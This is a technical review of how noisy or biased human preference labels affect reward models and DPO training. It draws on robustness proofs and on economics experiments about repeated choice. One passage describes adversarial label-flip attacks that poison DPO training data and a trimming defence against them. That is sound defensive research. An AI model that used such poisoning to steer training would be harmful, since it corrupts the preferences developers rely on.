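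Robust DPO's correction pushes the model harder toward every label, including the wrong ones. In ordinary DPO, each label pushes the model with a weight between 0 and 1, which shrinks as the model fits the label. Robust DPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to this weight, where ε is the flip rate, so a 20 percent flip rate adds one third. Because right labels outnumber wrong ones, the extra pushes combine to widen the model's gap between the two responses in the right direction. Conservative DPO, an earlier heuristic, instead subtracts ε from each weight.

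Flips also make labels less informative. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), which trains agents from comparisons alone, shows that randomly flipping labels with probability ε multiplies the average training update by 1 − 2ε without reducing the variance each label adds. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound that grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε) under such flips. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so matching the bound for unflipped data takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels.

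| Flip rate | Error bound grows by a factor of | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 1.67 | 2.8 times as many |
| 30% | 2.5 | 6.3 times as many |
| 40% | 5 | 25 times as many |

The simplest version of the bound also assumes that the language model scores answers with a weighted sum of fixed features and that its initial answers vary enough to cover those features.

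Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO on a model that continues film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1 and flipped 40 percent of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.88 and robust DPO reached 0.99, the same as DPO trained on the original labels. However, the test used exactly the kind of error that the proof assumes, and the filter had removed the closest pairs.

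A developer can also put the flip rate inside the choice formula, as Christiano and colleagues did. Chowdhury and colleagues object that this biases the loss, but *When Human Preferences Flip* proves that the biased loss still has its minimum in the right place if the flip rates in the formula are accurate.

### When the error rate varies from pair to pair

The flip algebra applies to each pair separately. If error rates vary between pairs but all stay below one half, the errors are order-preserving, meaning that judges still favour the better answer on every pair more often than not. Difficulty-dependent errors are normally order-preserving, because a judge who cannot tell two answers apart guesses at random and does no worse than chance. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* similarly proves for its agents that if errors become rarer as the gap grows, the average update keeps its direction and comparisons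 with large gaps keep almost their full weight.

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) considers two kinds of noisy label. Mislabelled data contain random flips, while uncertain data come from a Bradley-Terry judge whose reward gaps are divided by a number ω, so a higher ω makes every choice closer to random. Im and Li find an equivalent flip rate for each ω, and almost the same bound then covers both kinds of noise. Under this bound, the model will misrank very few new pairs if its internal representations of the two kinds of example form well-separated clusters. The flip rate it can tolerate approaches 50 percent as the dataset grows. The gap from 50 percent shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of (log N)/N, where N is the number of labels, so going from 1,000 to 100,000 labels makes it about eight times smaller.

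The bound applies early in training, before the loss has fallen far. Im and Li consider this realistic because developers often stop training early to avoid overfitting. Their examples are statements that a model learns to endorse or reject, which is a simpler task than comparing two long answers.

An experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also suggests that errors concentrated on close pairs do limited harm. Drawing labels from the Bradley-Terry model changed 33.6 percent of 300,000 labels, but the results still followed the scaling trend seen with perfect labels, with a slightly looser fit. The paper's theory predicts this trend only with more comparisons.

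Order-preserving errors can still distort how strong the preferences look. Suppose one pair has a true gap of 1.39 and a 30 percent flip rate, and another has a gap of 0.85 and a 5 percent flip rate. The fitted gaps are 0.49 and 0.75, so the weaker preference now looks stronger.

A flexible reward model can still rank both pairs correctly, but a limited one has to rank some pairs wrongly to get others right. For example, a reward model might be able to detect only which of two answers is more detailed. The detailed answer is better for the 60 percent of questions that are technical, and the brief one is better for the other 40 percent. Before any flips, judges pick the better answer 80 percent of the time, so detailed answers win 56 percent of comparisons. The model learns to score detailed answers higher and so ranks 60 percent of pairs correctly.

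Now suppose the flip rate is 40 percent on technical questions, which are hard to judge, and 5 percent on the rest. Detailed answers win only 43 percent of comparisons, so the model learns to prefer brevity and ranks only 40 percent of pairs correctly, even though both flip rates are below 50 percent. With random flips at the same average rate, 26 percent, detailed answers would have won 53 percent of comparisons.

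Symmetric losses make the cause easy to see. In these losses, the penalty L for a label and the penalty for its opposite always add up to the same constant C. With error rate ε, the average penalty on a pair is

(1 − ε)L + ε(C − L) = (1 − 2ε)L + εC

The last term is the same whatever the model predicts, so errors multiply the pair's influence by 1 − 2ε. Random flips reduce every pair's influence equally and leave the best model unchanged. In the example, though, technical questions keep 20 percent of their influence and the others keep 90 percent, so the others determine what the model learns even though they are the minority.

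*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) proposes a symmetric loss and proves that error rates below one half leave its optimum unchanged, even when the rates differ between pairs. The analysis assumes that some available reward function fits every correct preference, which was not true of the one-feature model.

One of the paper's experiments also departs from this assumption. The researchers labelled 1,429 pairs of laps in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 by lap time, so the labels contained no judging errors, but they let the reward model adjust only the weight on progress along the track, and it could not fit every pair. The ordinary loss gave progress a weight of 0.5 and the symmetric loss gave it 7.0, which produced laps about seven seconds faster. With the ordinary loss, the pairs that the model could not fit had affected the weight as much as all the others combined.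 With the symmetric loss, labels that the model confidently contradicts stop affecting training. This helps when the label is wrong or impossible to fit, but it slows learning when the model is confidently mistaken. The advantage was less clear with human labels. On a simulated moon landing, success was 70 percent with the symmetric loss and 50 percent with the ordinary one, a difference that could easily be chance.

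### When errors favour one side

Directional errors can break the condition that all these results share. Suppose the better of two answers has a true advantage of 0.5, but it is also shorter, and a judge who is impressed by length gives the longer answer an extra point. The judge chooses as if the gap were −0.5:

P = 1 / [1 + exp(0.5)] = 0.38

The better answer now wins only 38 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent without the bias. This error is order-reversing, so collecting more labels makes the majority vote less accurate. A single label is wrong 62 percent of the time, a majority of 11 labels 80 percent, and a majority of 101 labels more than 99 percent. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* makes the same point about training, where the wrong labels dominate the updates if errors are likely enough.

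Robust DPO makes this mistake larger. If the developer sets the flip rate to 20 percent, the correction treats the 38 percent as a true rate of 30 percent that random flips moved toward 50, and the fitted gap grows from −0.5 to −0.87. The method enlarges every gap, even when the gap has the wrong sign.

The bias barely changes the overall error rate. When the longer answer is better, the bias raises that answer's chance of winning from 62 to 82 percent. If short and long answers are better equally often, the judge is wrong 40 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent without the bias. A model could learn to prefer the wrong answer on half of the close pairs in a dataset whose error rate looks ordinary. Pairs with true gaps above one point keep their order, so the damage depends on how many pairs are close. Annotation records suggest that real annotators make directional errors.

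The robustness proof in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* does not cover the paper's own example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's. The paper allows one error rate when the first-listed answer is better and another when the second is better. In the proof, hypothetically shuffling the order of the answers turns these two rates into a single average flip rate. Shuffling removes a bias toward whichever answer comes first, and *Ordinal Credit Assignment* likewise finds that such a bias adds only variance if the order is unrelated to what the agent did. But shuffling cannot remove a preference for GPT-4's style, because the style stays with the answer in either position. This annotator is also wrong on every pair where GPT-3.5 gave the better answer, while the theorem requires both error rates to be below 50 percent.

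### What labels alone cannot reveal

A developer might hope to estimate each pair's error rate and correct for it. But even unlimited labels on a pair reveal only how often each answer wins, and many combinations of error rate and reward gap predict the same result. If A wins 68 percent of the time, all of these explanations fit:

| Flip rate on this pair | Probability before flips | True gap |
|---|---|---|
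| 0% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 27.5% | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 32% | 1.00 | Unlimited |

Statisticians call this an identification problem. It is easier if every pair has the same flip rate, because other pairs then provide evidence about that rate. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each 68 percent of the time. Without flips, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A beats C 82 percent of the time. With 20 percent flips, it predicts 76 percent. With enough comparisons, we could distinguish these two cases, provided that the Bradley-Terry curve describes the judges exactly. If every pair can have its own flip rate, some choice of rates can explain either result.

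*When Human Preferences Flip* restricts the possible error patterns by making the flip rate depend on a few features, such as the lengths of the answers. It proves that training recovers the true preferences if the estimated flip rates are accurate, and that the estimated flip rates converge if the preferences are already accurate. Neither result shows that a developer can recover both the preferences and the flip rates from labels alone. The features are also the same whichever answer the label favours, so the estimated flip rate for a pair cannot be higher when the label favours the longer answer.

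Directional errors are even harder to detect. If a bias towards length leads a judge to choose the longer answer 62 percent of the time, the labels look exactly like those of an unbiased judge comparing a better long answer with a worse short one. Distinguishing the two requires other evidence, such as questions with known answers or judges' reconsidered choices.

Held-out labels do not provide this evidence. Chowdhury and colleagues treat the flip rate ε as known in their proofs, but in practice they choose it by cross-validation, testing several values on labels the model has not seen. With random flips, a model that ranks a share s of pairs correctly will agree with ε + (1 − 2ε)s of the noisy labels, so the more accurate model still scores higher. With directional errors, the test favours a model that has learned the judges' bias.

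### Settling for the right order

The fitted gaps matter less if the reward model only has to rank answers. Sun and colleagues call this goal "order consistency", meaning that the model should give the truly better of two answers the higher score. This is enough for best-of-N selection, even if the gaps between scores are distorted.

*On Symmetric Losses* proves that ranking responses in the correct order is also enough for training to improve a language model over its starting point. The result may still be worse than it could be. Training usually balances reward against a penalty for departing from the starting model, so a reward model that shrinks the gaps between responses' scores produces a smaller change. If it shrinks them unevenly, no single adjustment to the penalty fully corrects for this.

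Sun and colleagues assume that annotators are more accurate when the true gap between two responses is larger, and are never worse than a coin toss. This allows for errors that become more common as comparisons get harder, but not for cases where annotators usually prefer the worse response. Their main guarantee is also weak at realistic error rates. A model must agree with more than 98.4 percent of the labels before the formula guarantees that it does better than a coin toss. If 38 percent of new labels are wrong, even a perfect ranking agrees with only 62 percent of them.

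Their experiments support the idea better. They used an existing reward model as the annotator and made it err more often on close pairs, with overall error rates from 5 to 38 percent. They then compared Bradley-Terry reward models with classifiers that predict whether an answer will win without seeing its opponent. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10 percent of labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance fell less as errors increased. A method that doesn't estimate exact gaps can therefore be more robust, at least when annotators are more likely than not to pick the better answer in every pair.

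### Guarantees against the worst case

Some methods avoid assuming a particular pattern of errors. They set a limit on how wrong the labels can be and train for the worst case within it. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, apply this idea to the probability that judges prefer an answer. If the data put this probability at q, their method, DPO-PRO, considers every probability p that satisfies

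(p − q)² ≤ ρ q(1 − q)

and trains against whichever p is worst for the current model. The number ρ sets the degree of caution. If q is 0.7 and ρ is 0.1, p can range from 0.56 to 0.84. Preparing for the worst case shrinks the learned gap from 0.85 to 0.22.

In the earlier length example, judges favour the worse answer 62 percent of the time. With ρ at 0.1, p can fall to 0.47, so the range includes one half and the safest choice is to score the two answers equally. DPO-PRO would not find the better answer, but it would avoid learning the wrong preference. At this setting it can neutralise only majorities of up to 65 percent, so it would learn the wrong preference if the bias were stronger than that.

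DPO-PRO also needs more than one yes-or-no label per pair. With a single label, q is 0 or 1, so the permitted range has no width and the method becomes ordinary DPO. Developers can average several annotators' votes or use scores from a language model, but averaging does not remove a bias that the annotators share.

Kim and colleagues tested how much this caution reduces performance on a task in which a language model designs reward functions for allocating health workers' phone calls. Without added noise, DPO-PRO won 35.3 percent of comparisons and ordinary DPO won 55.0 percent. With 30 percent flips, DPO-PRO won 63.9 percent and DPO 45.0 percent. Strangely, DPO-PRO did much better with noise than without it, so these figures may not accurately measure the reduction. The trade-off was smaller on a general chatbot dataset. With ρ at 0.1, DPO-PRO won 27.2 percent without noise and DPO won 29.8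 percent. With 60 percent flips, DPO-PRO won 24.1 percent and DPO 21.8 percent. Both tests applied the same flip rate to every pair, so neither covered the directional errors for which a worst-case method might be most useful.

The method in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* protects against any set of up to K flips, including flips that all favour longer answers. It assumes a model that scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features. In such a model, flipping a pair changes the training update by a fixed amount, which depends on how much the two answers' features differ. The developer can therefore calculate each pair's potential impact in advance and remove the K pairs with the largest. The bound on the remaining damage includes the useful information lost with those pairs and the largest effect that K flips could have on the rest. The guarantee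 no longer holds if K is lower than the true number of flips, but a developer who sets K too high needlessly discards good data.

The guarantee is weak at high error rates. If every pair has the same potential impact and K is 30 percent of the dataset, the bound allows the update to change by slightly more than the largest update the original labels could produce, so the errors could cancel the training signal completely. The method works best when impacts differ widely and the errors fall on the pairs it removes.

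The experiments show the same dependence. The researchers flipped 48,000 of 160,000 training labels from SHP and measured how far each resulting model was from one trained on the original labels. When the flips targeted the highest-impact pairs, trimming cut this distance from 0.155 to 0.018. When an attacker chose flips to steer the model toward a particular target, trimming reduced the distance by only 9 percent compared with a version of DPO that had the same additional penalty on large changes. In both cases, the goal was to match the model trained on the original labels, including any errors people had already made in them.

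## Repeated-choice experiments: which pairs people get wrong

The robustness proofs depend on how often judges err on each pair, which cannot be measured from a single label per pair. Asking the same person the same question twice partly measures it. Economists have run such experiments for decades. They usually use lotteries because participants can see every prize and probability, and the experimenter can pay them based on their choices.

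Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, used a typical design. In one question, participants chose between a lottery with a 75% chance of 38 tokens and a 25% chance of 77, and a lottery with equal chances of 16 or 94 tokens (20 tokens were worth a dollar). The experimenters repeated the question later, among other questions and without warning. They gave participants no feedback and paid them for only one randomly chosen decision, so picking each lottery once did not earn a share of both.

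### How often people reverse themselves

In repeated-choice experiments, people often reverse 20 to 30 percent of their choices. In *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, Loomes and Sugden (1998) showed 92 people 45 pairs of lotteries twice. The second choice differed from the first 18.3 percent of the time.

Such averages depend heavily on the pairs. Agranov and Ortoleva used a pilot study to sort ten pairs of lotteries. Most pilot participants quickly chose the same lottery in "easy" pairs, but they were slow and split about evenly on "hard" ones. In three further pairs, one lottery dominated the other, meaning that it gave at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more. In the main experiment, 80 students answered each question three times. Between 39 and 51 percent of them answered inconsistently on each hard pair, compared with at most 3 percent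 on each easy pair and 6 percent on each dominated one. Three inconsistent answers split two to one, so two of the three possible comparisons between them disagree. The reversal rate was therefore 26 to 34 percent on the hard pairs and at most 2 percent on the easy ones.

The pilot makes this result partly circular, since pairs that divided one group of students will probably divide another. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, avoided the problem by estimating each participant's utility function from 20 separate pairs. They asked 103 students in Zurich about 37 other pairs, four times each. Seven came from Agranov and Ortoleva, and the other 30 were new pairs that ranged between easy and hard. Participants were inconsistent on 1.5 percent of the easy pairs, 16 percent of the new pairs and 50 percent of the hard ones. Across the 37 pairs, the correlation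 between consistency and the gap in estimated utility was 0.71.

Across all 37 pairs, two answers picked at random from a person's four answers to the same pair would differ about 10 percent of the time, roughly half the rate that Loomes and Sugden found. The choice of lotteries could easily explain the lower rate, so an average reversal rate from one set of pairs can't be assumed to apply to another.

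Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, dispute the role of difficulty. They repeated the experiment with 109 students in Rome and new lotteries, and found inconsistency on 34 percent of easy pairs and 38 percent of hard ones. They attribute the inconsistency to conflicts between eye-catching features, such as the chance of winning nothing and the chance of winning the top prize. But their easy pairs do not look easy. One is a choice between a 37.5 percent chance of 10 and a 12.5 percent chance of 30, which have the same expected payoff. Agranov and Ortoleva's easy pairs differed in expected payoff by at least 15 tokens and their hard pairs by at most 7.25, whereas in the Rome experiment the differences for easy and hard pairs overlap. Since the two groups hardly differ in difficulty, the small gap in inconsistency between them is weak evidence that difficulty does not matter.

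### The test that sinks the constant-error model

If people err at the same rate ε on every pair, the reversal rate is 2ε(1 − ε), so a reversal rate of 18.3 percent implies an error rate of 10.2 percent. At that error rate, Loomes and Sugden's participants should have chosen the worse lottery about 94 times in the 920 decisions where one lottery was plainly worse, but they chose it 13 times.

Chance cannot explain the difference, because a count with an expected value of 94 would normally vary by only about nine. Working backward from the 13 mistakes doesn't explain it either, because they imply an error rate of 1.4 percent and therefore a reversal rate of 2.8 percent, far below the observed rate.

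The model's prediction becomes less accurate if some people are more careless than others. Suppose half of the participants never err and the other half produce all the reversals. The careless half must then have a reversal rate of 36.6 percent, which requires an error rate of 24 percent. The average error rate rises to 12 percent, and the model predicts 111 choices of the worse lottery instead of 94. Any other mixture of careful and careless people also raises the prediction, because the reversal rate grows more slowly as the error rate approaches one half.

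B-Pref's Mistake teacher errs at almost exactly the rate estimated with the model here, even when the difference between two clips is obvious. People who were about as inconsistent overall chose a plainly worse option 1.4 percent of the time, and made the rest of their errors on pairs where neither option was plainly worse.

### What replaced constant error

Economists cared about error models because they were testing expected utility theory, which values a lottery by averaging the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. People often break the theory's rules, and whether a pattern of choices counts as a real violation or as noise depends on the kind of noise the researcher assumes. Harless and Camerer (1994) assumed constant error when they compared theories of risky choice. Hey and Orme (1994) fitted each participant's choices with a Fechnerian model, which adds a normally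 distributed error to the difference in value between the two lotteries. Ballinger and Wilcox (1997) and Carbone (1998) compared error models, and constant error did poorly in both studies.

The Fechnerian model has trouble explaining choices between a dominated lottery and a better one. In one of Agranov and Ortoleva's pairs, the first lottery pays 17 tokens for certain and the second pays 17 or 18 with equal probability. The second pays half a token (2.5 cents) more on average. If errors depended only on the utility gap, people should choose almost at random. Yet only 6 percent of participants gave inconsistent answers, while at least 39 percent did on hard pairs whose expected payoffs differed by as much as 7.25 tokens. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, who defend the link between errors and utility gaps, acknowledge the problem. Four of their 103 participants were inconsistent when choosing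 between 98 and 103 tokens, both paid for certain, although the estimated utility gap was as small as on many hard pairs.

Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, compared the models on the choices of the same 92 participants. The best model combined random preferences with a small tremble that faded as people gained experience. A person whose attitude to risk varies from moment to moment will reverse many choices between a safe lottery and a risky one, but will never choose a dominated lottery, since every attitude to risk favours more money over less. The tremble accounts for the 13 choices of a dominated lottery.

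Random flips therefore do describe some human errors. If all 13 choices were slips, the flip rate was about 1.4 percent on average and falling, well below the 10 to 40 percent that benchmarks use. The observed rates apply when dominance is easy to see, since people choose dominated lotteries more often when the display hides the dominance.

### Equal gaps, unequal errors

Tversky and Russo's 1969 rectangle experiment shows the same problem in a task with a correct answer. Inmates of a Michigan prison picked the rectangle with the larger area from each of many pairs. From these rectangles, He and Natenzon single out three. The first is slightly larger than the other two, which have equal areas. The first and second have similar shapes, while the third has a different shape. Participants correctly chose the first over the second 85 percent of the time, but over the third only 67 percent. They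 split evenly between the second and third.

No Fechnerian model can fit these numbers. The even split implies that the second and third rectangles have the same utility, so the first should beat both equally often.

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model anyway has a side effect that matters for reward models. With the same number of comparisons on each pair, the best fit is as follows:

| Comparison | Observed | Bradley-Terry fit |
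|---|---|---|
| First chosen over second (similar shapes) | 85% | 78% |
| First chosen over third (different shapes) | 67% | 74% |
| Third chosen over second (equal areas) | 50% | 57% |

The fitted model scores the third rectangle above the second, although they are equally large. The third lost to the first less often than the second did because it was harder to compare with the first, and the model can represent this only as greater size.

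The model would make the same mistake even if the second rectangle were slightly larger than the third and won 55 percent of their direct comparisons. When every pair is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry scores rank the rectangles by total wins. The second rectangle would win 15 percent of its comparisons with the first and 55 percent with the third, for a total of 70. The third would win 33 percent against the first and 45 percent against the second, for a total of 78, so it would still score higher. Judges would favour the larger rectangle in every pair, which is the condition most robustness proofs require. A model free to give each rectangle any score would still rank the second and third in the wrong order.

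Similar shapes are easier to compare because the errors in judging them partly cancel. In Thurstone's terms, if a tall rectangle looks larger than it is at some moment, another tall one probably does too, so the perceived difference between them stays about right. A correlation of 0.82 between the impressions of the two similar rectangles, with no correlation between either of them and the third, reproduces both the 85 percent and the 67 percent figures.

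### The moderate utility model

The moderate utility model covers this case by dividing the utility gap by a distance:

P(A, B) = F([u(A) − u(B)] / d(A, B))

F is the same kind of function as in the Fechnerian model, and d is a distance that measures how differentiated the options are. It is the same in both directions, and the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. If every pair has the same distance, the model becomes Fechnerian. With a logistic F, the model fits the rectangle data only if the first and third rectangles are about 2.4 times as far apart as the first and second.

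The psychologist Henry Halff proposed the formula in 1976. Junnan He and Paulo Natenzon later proved that a set of choice probabilities over finitely many options fits it if and only if the probabilities satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity. This means that if people usually choose A over B and B over C, the probability that they choose A over C is at least the smaller of those two probabilities.

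Half of the proof is short. The utility gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C, and the distance between A and C is at most the sum of the two distances. The ratio for A and C is therefore at least

(first gap + second gap) / (first distance + second distance)

This fraction always lies between the two original ratios. For example, gaps of 1 and 1 over distances of 1 and 2 give ratios of 1 and 0.5, and the combined ratio is 2/3. So A's advantage over C cannot fall below the smaller of the other two advantages. For the other half, He and Natenzon construct utilities and distances that reproduce any moderately transitive probabilities. They also show that without the limit on distances, the same formula could fit any probabilities that satisfy weak transitivity.

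The moderate utility model rules out many patterns of choice, even though it has an extra quantity for every pair. If A beats B and B beats C, each 95 percent of the time, weak transitivity allows A to beat C as little as 51 percent of the time, whereas the moderate utility model requires at least 95 percent. With five options, fewer than one in 17 of the orderings of choice probabilities that satisfy weak transitivity also satisfy moderate transitivity.

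The pattern also appears outside perception. In an experiment by Soltani, De Martino and Camerer, 21 Caltech students chose a lottery over a slightly worse version of it 95 percent of the time. They chose the same lottery over a riskier one only 78 percent of the time, although they were equally likely to choose the riskier lottery and the worse version when those two were paired. Female túngara frogs choosing between recorded mating calls also violate strong transitivity but satisfy the moderate condition. A review that He and Natenzon quote found that people frequently violate strong transitivity but satisfy the weak and moderate conditions with few exceptions.

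Choices reveal which options have higher utility and, in some cases, which of two pairs is closer together, but they do not determine the utilities and distances uniquely. A developer with one label per pair would have to assume a distance measure, perhaps based on how similar two answers are in wording or content, and check it against repeated judgements.

### A direct test of the Fechnerian model

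A more flexible Fechnerian model gives each option its own amount of noise, because some lotteries may be harder to value than others, as some answers may be harder to read. Its central assumption is that the noise around an option does not depend on the option it is compared with. Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012) tested this assumption in *Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk*.

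In the experiment, 138 students faced a safer bet and a riskier bet. The safer bet was a 90 percent chance of £10 for half of the students and a 65 percent chance of £10 for the rest. The riskier bet was a 25 percent chance of £40. Students chose between each bet and each of eight alternatives: certain payments of £4, £6, £8 and £10, and chances of 10, 15, 20 and 25 percent to win £60. They faced every choice three times.

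As the alternative improves, people switch away from the bet, and they switch more gradually when their valuation of the bet is noisier. When the alternatives were certain payments, students switched more gradually from the riskier bet, so their valuation of it looked noisier. When the alternatives were chances at £60, they switched more gradually from the safer bet. Under the flexible Fechnerian model, the valuation of the same bet should look noisier in both cases.

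Most students showed the shift individually, so it was not an artefact of averaging over different people. Among students who saw the 90 percent bet, 72 percent showed the shift and 13 percent showed the opposite. With the 65 percent bet, the shares were 74 and 15 percent. Three repetitions measure each person only roughly, but the resulting errors should not favour one direction so strongly.

Butler and colleagues show that random preferences can produce the result. Suppose a prize of x pounds has utility x^r. A person is cautious when r is 0.5 and keen on risk when r is 1.5, and their mood moves between the two. For each bet in each mood, the table gives the certain payment and the chance of winning £60 that would each be as good as the bet.

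| Bet | Certain payment, cautious | Certain payment, keen on risk | Chance of £60, cautious | Chance of £60, keen on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% chance of £10 | £4.23 | £7.50 | 26.5% | 4.4% |
| 25% chance of £40 | £2.50 | £15.87 | 20.4% | 13.6% |

How much a bet's value varies depends on what it is compared with. Measured as a sure amount of money, the riskier bet's value varies by more than £13 and the safer bet's by about £3. Measured as a chance of winning £60, the safer bet's value varies by 22 percentage points and the riskier bet's by only 7, because a change in mood affects the riskier bet and the chance of £60 in much the same way.

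Besides random preferences, a model by Pavlo Blavatskyy also reproduces the shift. It measures each lottery against the best lottery that both options dominate. Nathaniel Wilcox's model, which scales the utility gap by the range of prizes on offer, explains only the choices between a gamble and a sure payment. The moderate utility model could explain the result by placing the two risky gambles close together, but Butler and colleagues did not test it.

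Judgements of text might show a similar effect. A judge who wavers over how much detail matters might choose inconsistently between a long answer and a short one, but consistently between two long ones. An error rate assigned to the judge or to a single answer would not capture this difference between pairs.

### Is some of the variation deliberate?

A reversal may be deliberate. For example, a person might have two standards for judging lotteries A and B. By one standard, A is worth 10 and B is worth 4, and by the other, A is worth 4 and B is worth 10. Choosing either lottery risks getting only 4. If a coin toss between them is worth the average of the two, it is worth 7 by both standards, so a cautious person may prefer to toss a coin. Several economic theories allow for this preference, which could lead someone to vary their answers when the choice is repeated.

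To test whether people vary their answers deliberately, Agranov and Ortoleva asked some questions three times in a row and told participants in advance that the questions would repeat. Even so, 71 percent of participants gave inconsistent answers at least once, compared with 90 percent when the repetitions were far apart. Nearly all of the inconsistencies in the consecutive repetitions were on hard pairs. Once per question, participants could also pay one token, or five cents, to let a simulated coin decide, and 29 percent did so at least once. In a questionnaire, most of those who had varied their answers said they had done so deliberately, often mentioning hedging or diversification. In a follow-up with stakes ten times as high, half of the participants still varied their answers to a single question.

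The inference depends on Agranov and Ortoleva's stated assumption that a person's mood does not change between two consecutive repetitions and that the person does not think the question through again. If a new random influence affects each repetition, ordinary noise could also produce inconsistent answers in a row.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that noise explains most of the variation. Agranov and Ortoleva had reported that utility gaps predicted inconsistency poorly once they controlled for whether a pair was hard. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that the hard pairs were the ones with small gaps, so controlling for "hard" and "easy" removed the effect of the gap. Their own data suggest the original claim may be partly right. On the seven pairs taken from the earlier study, utility gaps alone accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in consistency, and adding labels for hard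 and dominated pairs raised this to about 25 percent. Part of the increase may come from imprecise estimates of utility, and part from the dominated pair, on which people were consistent despite the small gap. Still, the utility gap leaves out much of what makes a pair hard.

Their most direct test compared what people chose with what they asked for. After the repeated choices, participants could set their chance of getting the first lottery in each pair at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, the same shares that four repeated choices can produce. Participants made 945 requests for a 25, 50 or 75 percent chance, and only 15 percent of these matched how often they had chosen the first lottery earlier.

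An exact match is a strict test, because someone who wants a 50 percent mixture and tosses a mental coin each time will split four choices evenly only 37.5 percent of the time. Still, if everyone had randomized this way, about 41 percent of the mixtures would have matched. Participants' earlier inconsistency mostly did not come from a wish to mix. In 61 percent of the cases where they asked for a mixture, they had earlier chosen the same lottery all four times, and on about half of the pairs where they had been inconsistent, they later asked for one lottery with certainty.

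Two further experiments by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues measured how often people randomize when they can. In the first, participants chose a free coin toss on 4.7 percent of pairs, and on 5.5 percent when the experimenters halved all the prizes, which brings the lotteries closer in value. In the second, they chose the coin 11.9 percent of the time when it was free and 4.5 percent of the time when it cost between 10 and 50 pence. Of the 221 participants, 165 never paid for a toss. When asked about their repeated choices, most said they had tried to be consistent. Of the 31 who said they had not, 12 described a change of mind and 10 described hedging.

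These experiments spread the repetitions out, so they do not overturn Agranov and Ortoleva's result for announced repetitions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people randomize on purpose when the opportunity is obvious. Announcing the repetitions may also suggest to participants that the experimenter expects varied answers.

Manghi and colleagues also repeated each question in a row and found inconsistency on 20 percent of easy pairs and 27 percent of hard ones, down from 34 and 38 percent when the repetitions were spread out. They attribute the decline to noise and the remaining inconsistency to deliberate choice. However, they asked each question four times when the repetitions were spread out and only three times in a row. Having fewer chances to be inconsistent would by itself lower the rates to roughly 26 to 29 percent on easy pairs and 29 to 33 percent on hard ones. The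 effect of asking in a row is therefore smaller than it looks, especially on hard pairs, and the remaining inconsistency could still be noise that recurs each time a question is asked.

In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney ran a separate experiment to distinguish noisy choice from a taste for mixing and from incomplete preferences, in which a person cannot rank the two options. Noise explained most of the mixtures, and the other two explained a small proportion. Deliberate randomization seems real but uncommon when people do not expect to see a question again, as is usual for people labelling chatbot answers. The dispute has limited bearing on the comparison with random flips, because whether people waver or hedge, they do it on pairs without a clear winner and almost never on pairs with one.

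### From lotteries to text

Lottery experiments are better evidence for which kinds of pairs people answer inconsistently than for how often they do so. A similar pattern appears in very different tasks. People judging rectangles are less accurate when the shapes differ, and people choosing lotteries are less consistent when neither is clearly better. Agranov and Ortoleva also ran short follow-ups on two other kinds of question, telling participants that each question would be asked three times in a row. 34 percent of participants varied their answers when choosing between sums of money at different dates, and 42 percent did when choosing between ways of dividing money among participants. In a later survey, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022), they report that the desire to randomize also appears in games and in gambles with unknown odds, and that people who show it in one setting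 tend to show it in others.

Error rates could be considerably different for text than for lotteries. A lottery has a few prizes and probabilities, all visible at a glance, while a chatbot answer may run to several hundred words, and the reader has to weigh its accuracy, tone and completeness. If two answers are identical except for one false statement, the one containing it is plainly worse, like a dominated lottery. But a reader who skims may not notice the statement, or may not know that it is false, so the error rate on such pairs is probably higher than the 1.4 percent found for dominated lotteries. Participants in lottery experiments also choose for themselves and receive the prize, whereas annotators judge on behalf of other people and usually gain nothing from picking the better answer.

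How developers collect pairs also affects the error rate. Two answers sampled from the same chatbot may be similar, which makes them easier to compare, but they may also be almost equally good. Answers from different systems may differ more in quality but be harder to compare. Under the moderate utility model, the error rate depends on the ratio of the reward gap to the dissimilarity of the answers, so a small reward gap does not reliably indicate a hard pair.

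Repeated choices also cannot show whether errors lean in one direction. The earlier judge who was impressed by length picked the better, shorter answer 38 percent of the time, while an unbiased judge picked it 62 percent of the time. Both would reverse 47 percent of their choices when asked again, because the reversal rate, 2e(1 − e), is the same whether the error rate e is 38 or 62 percent. A judge who picks the longer answer 95 percent of the time, whatever its quality, would reverse fewer than 10 percent of choices and look unusually reliable.

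## Stakes, effort and response time

Annotators usually gain nothing from picking the better answer, so some errors in preference labels may come from low effort and might disappear if annotators had more at stake.

The utility gap is easy to confuse with the payment for a correct choice and with the effort of reading, counting or checking that a pair demands. A false statement in a long medical answer makes that answer much worse and takes a lot of effort to find, but finding it may earn the annotator nothing. Lottery experiments tie the gap to the payment, because a participant who chooses wrongly loses exactly the difference in utility. When Alós-Ferrer and colleagues halved all the prizes, they both lowered the stakes and narrowed the gap.

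### Buying accuracy with attention

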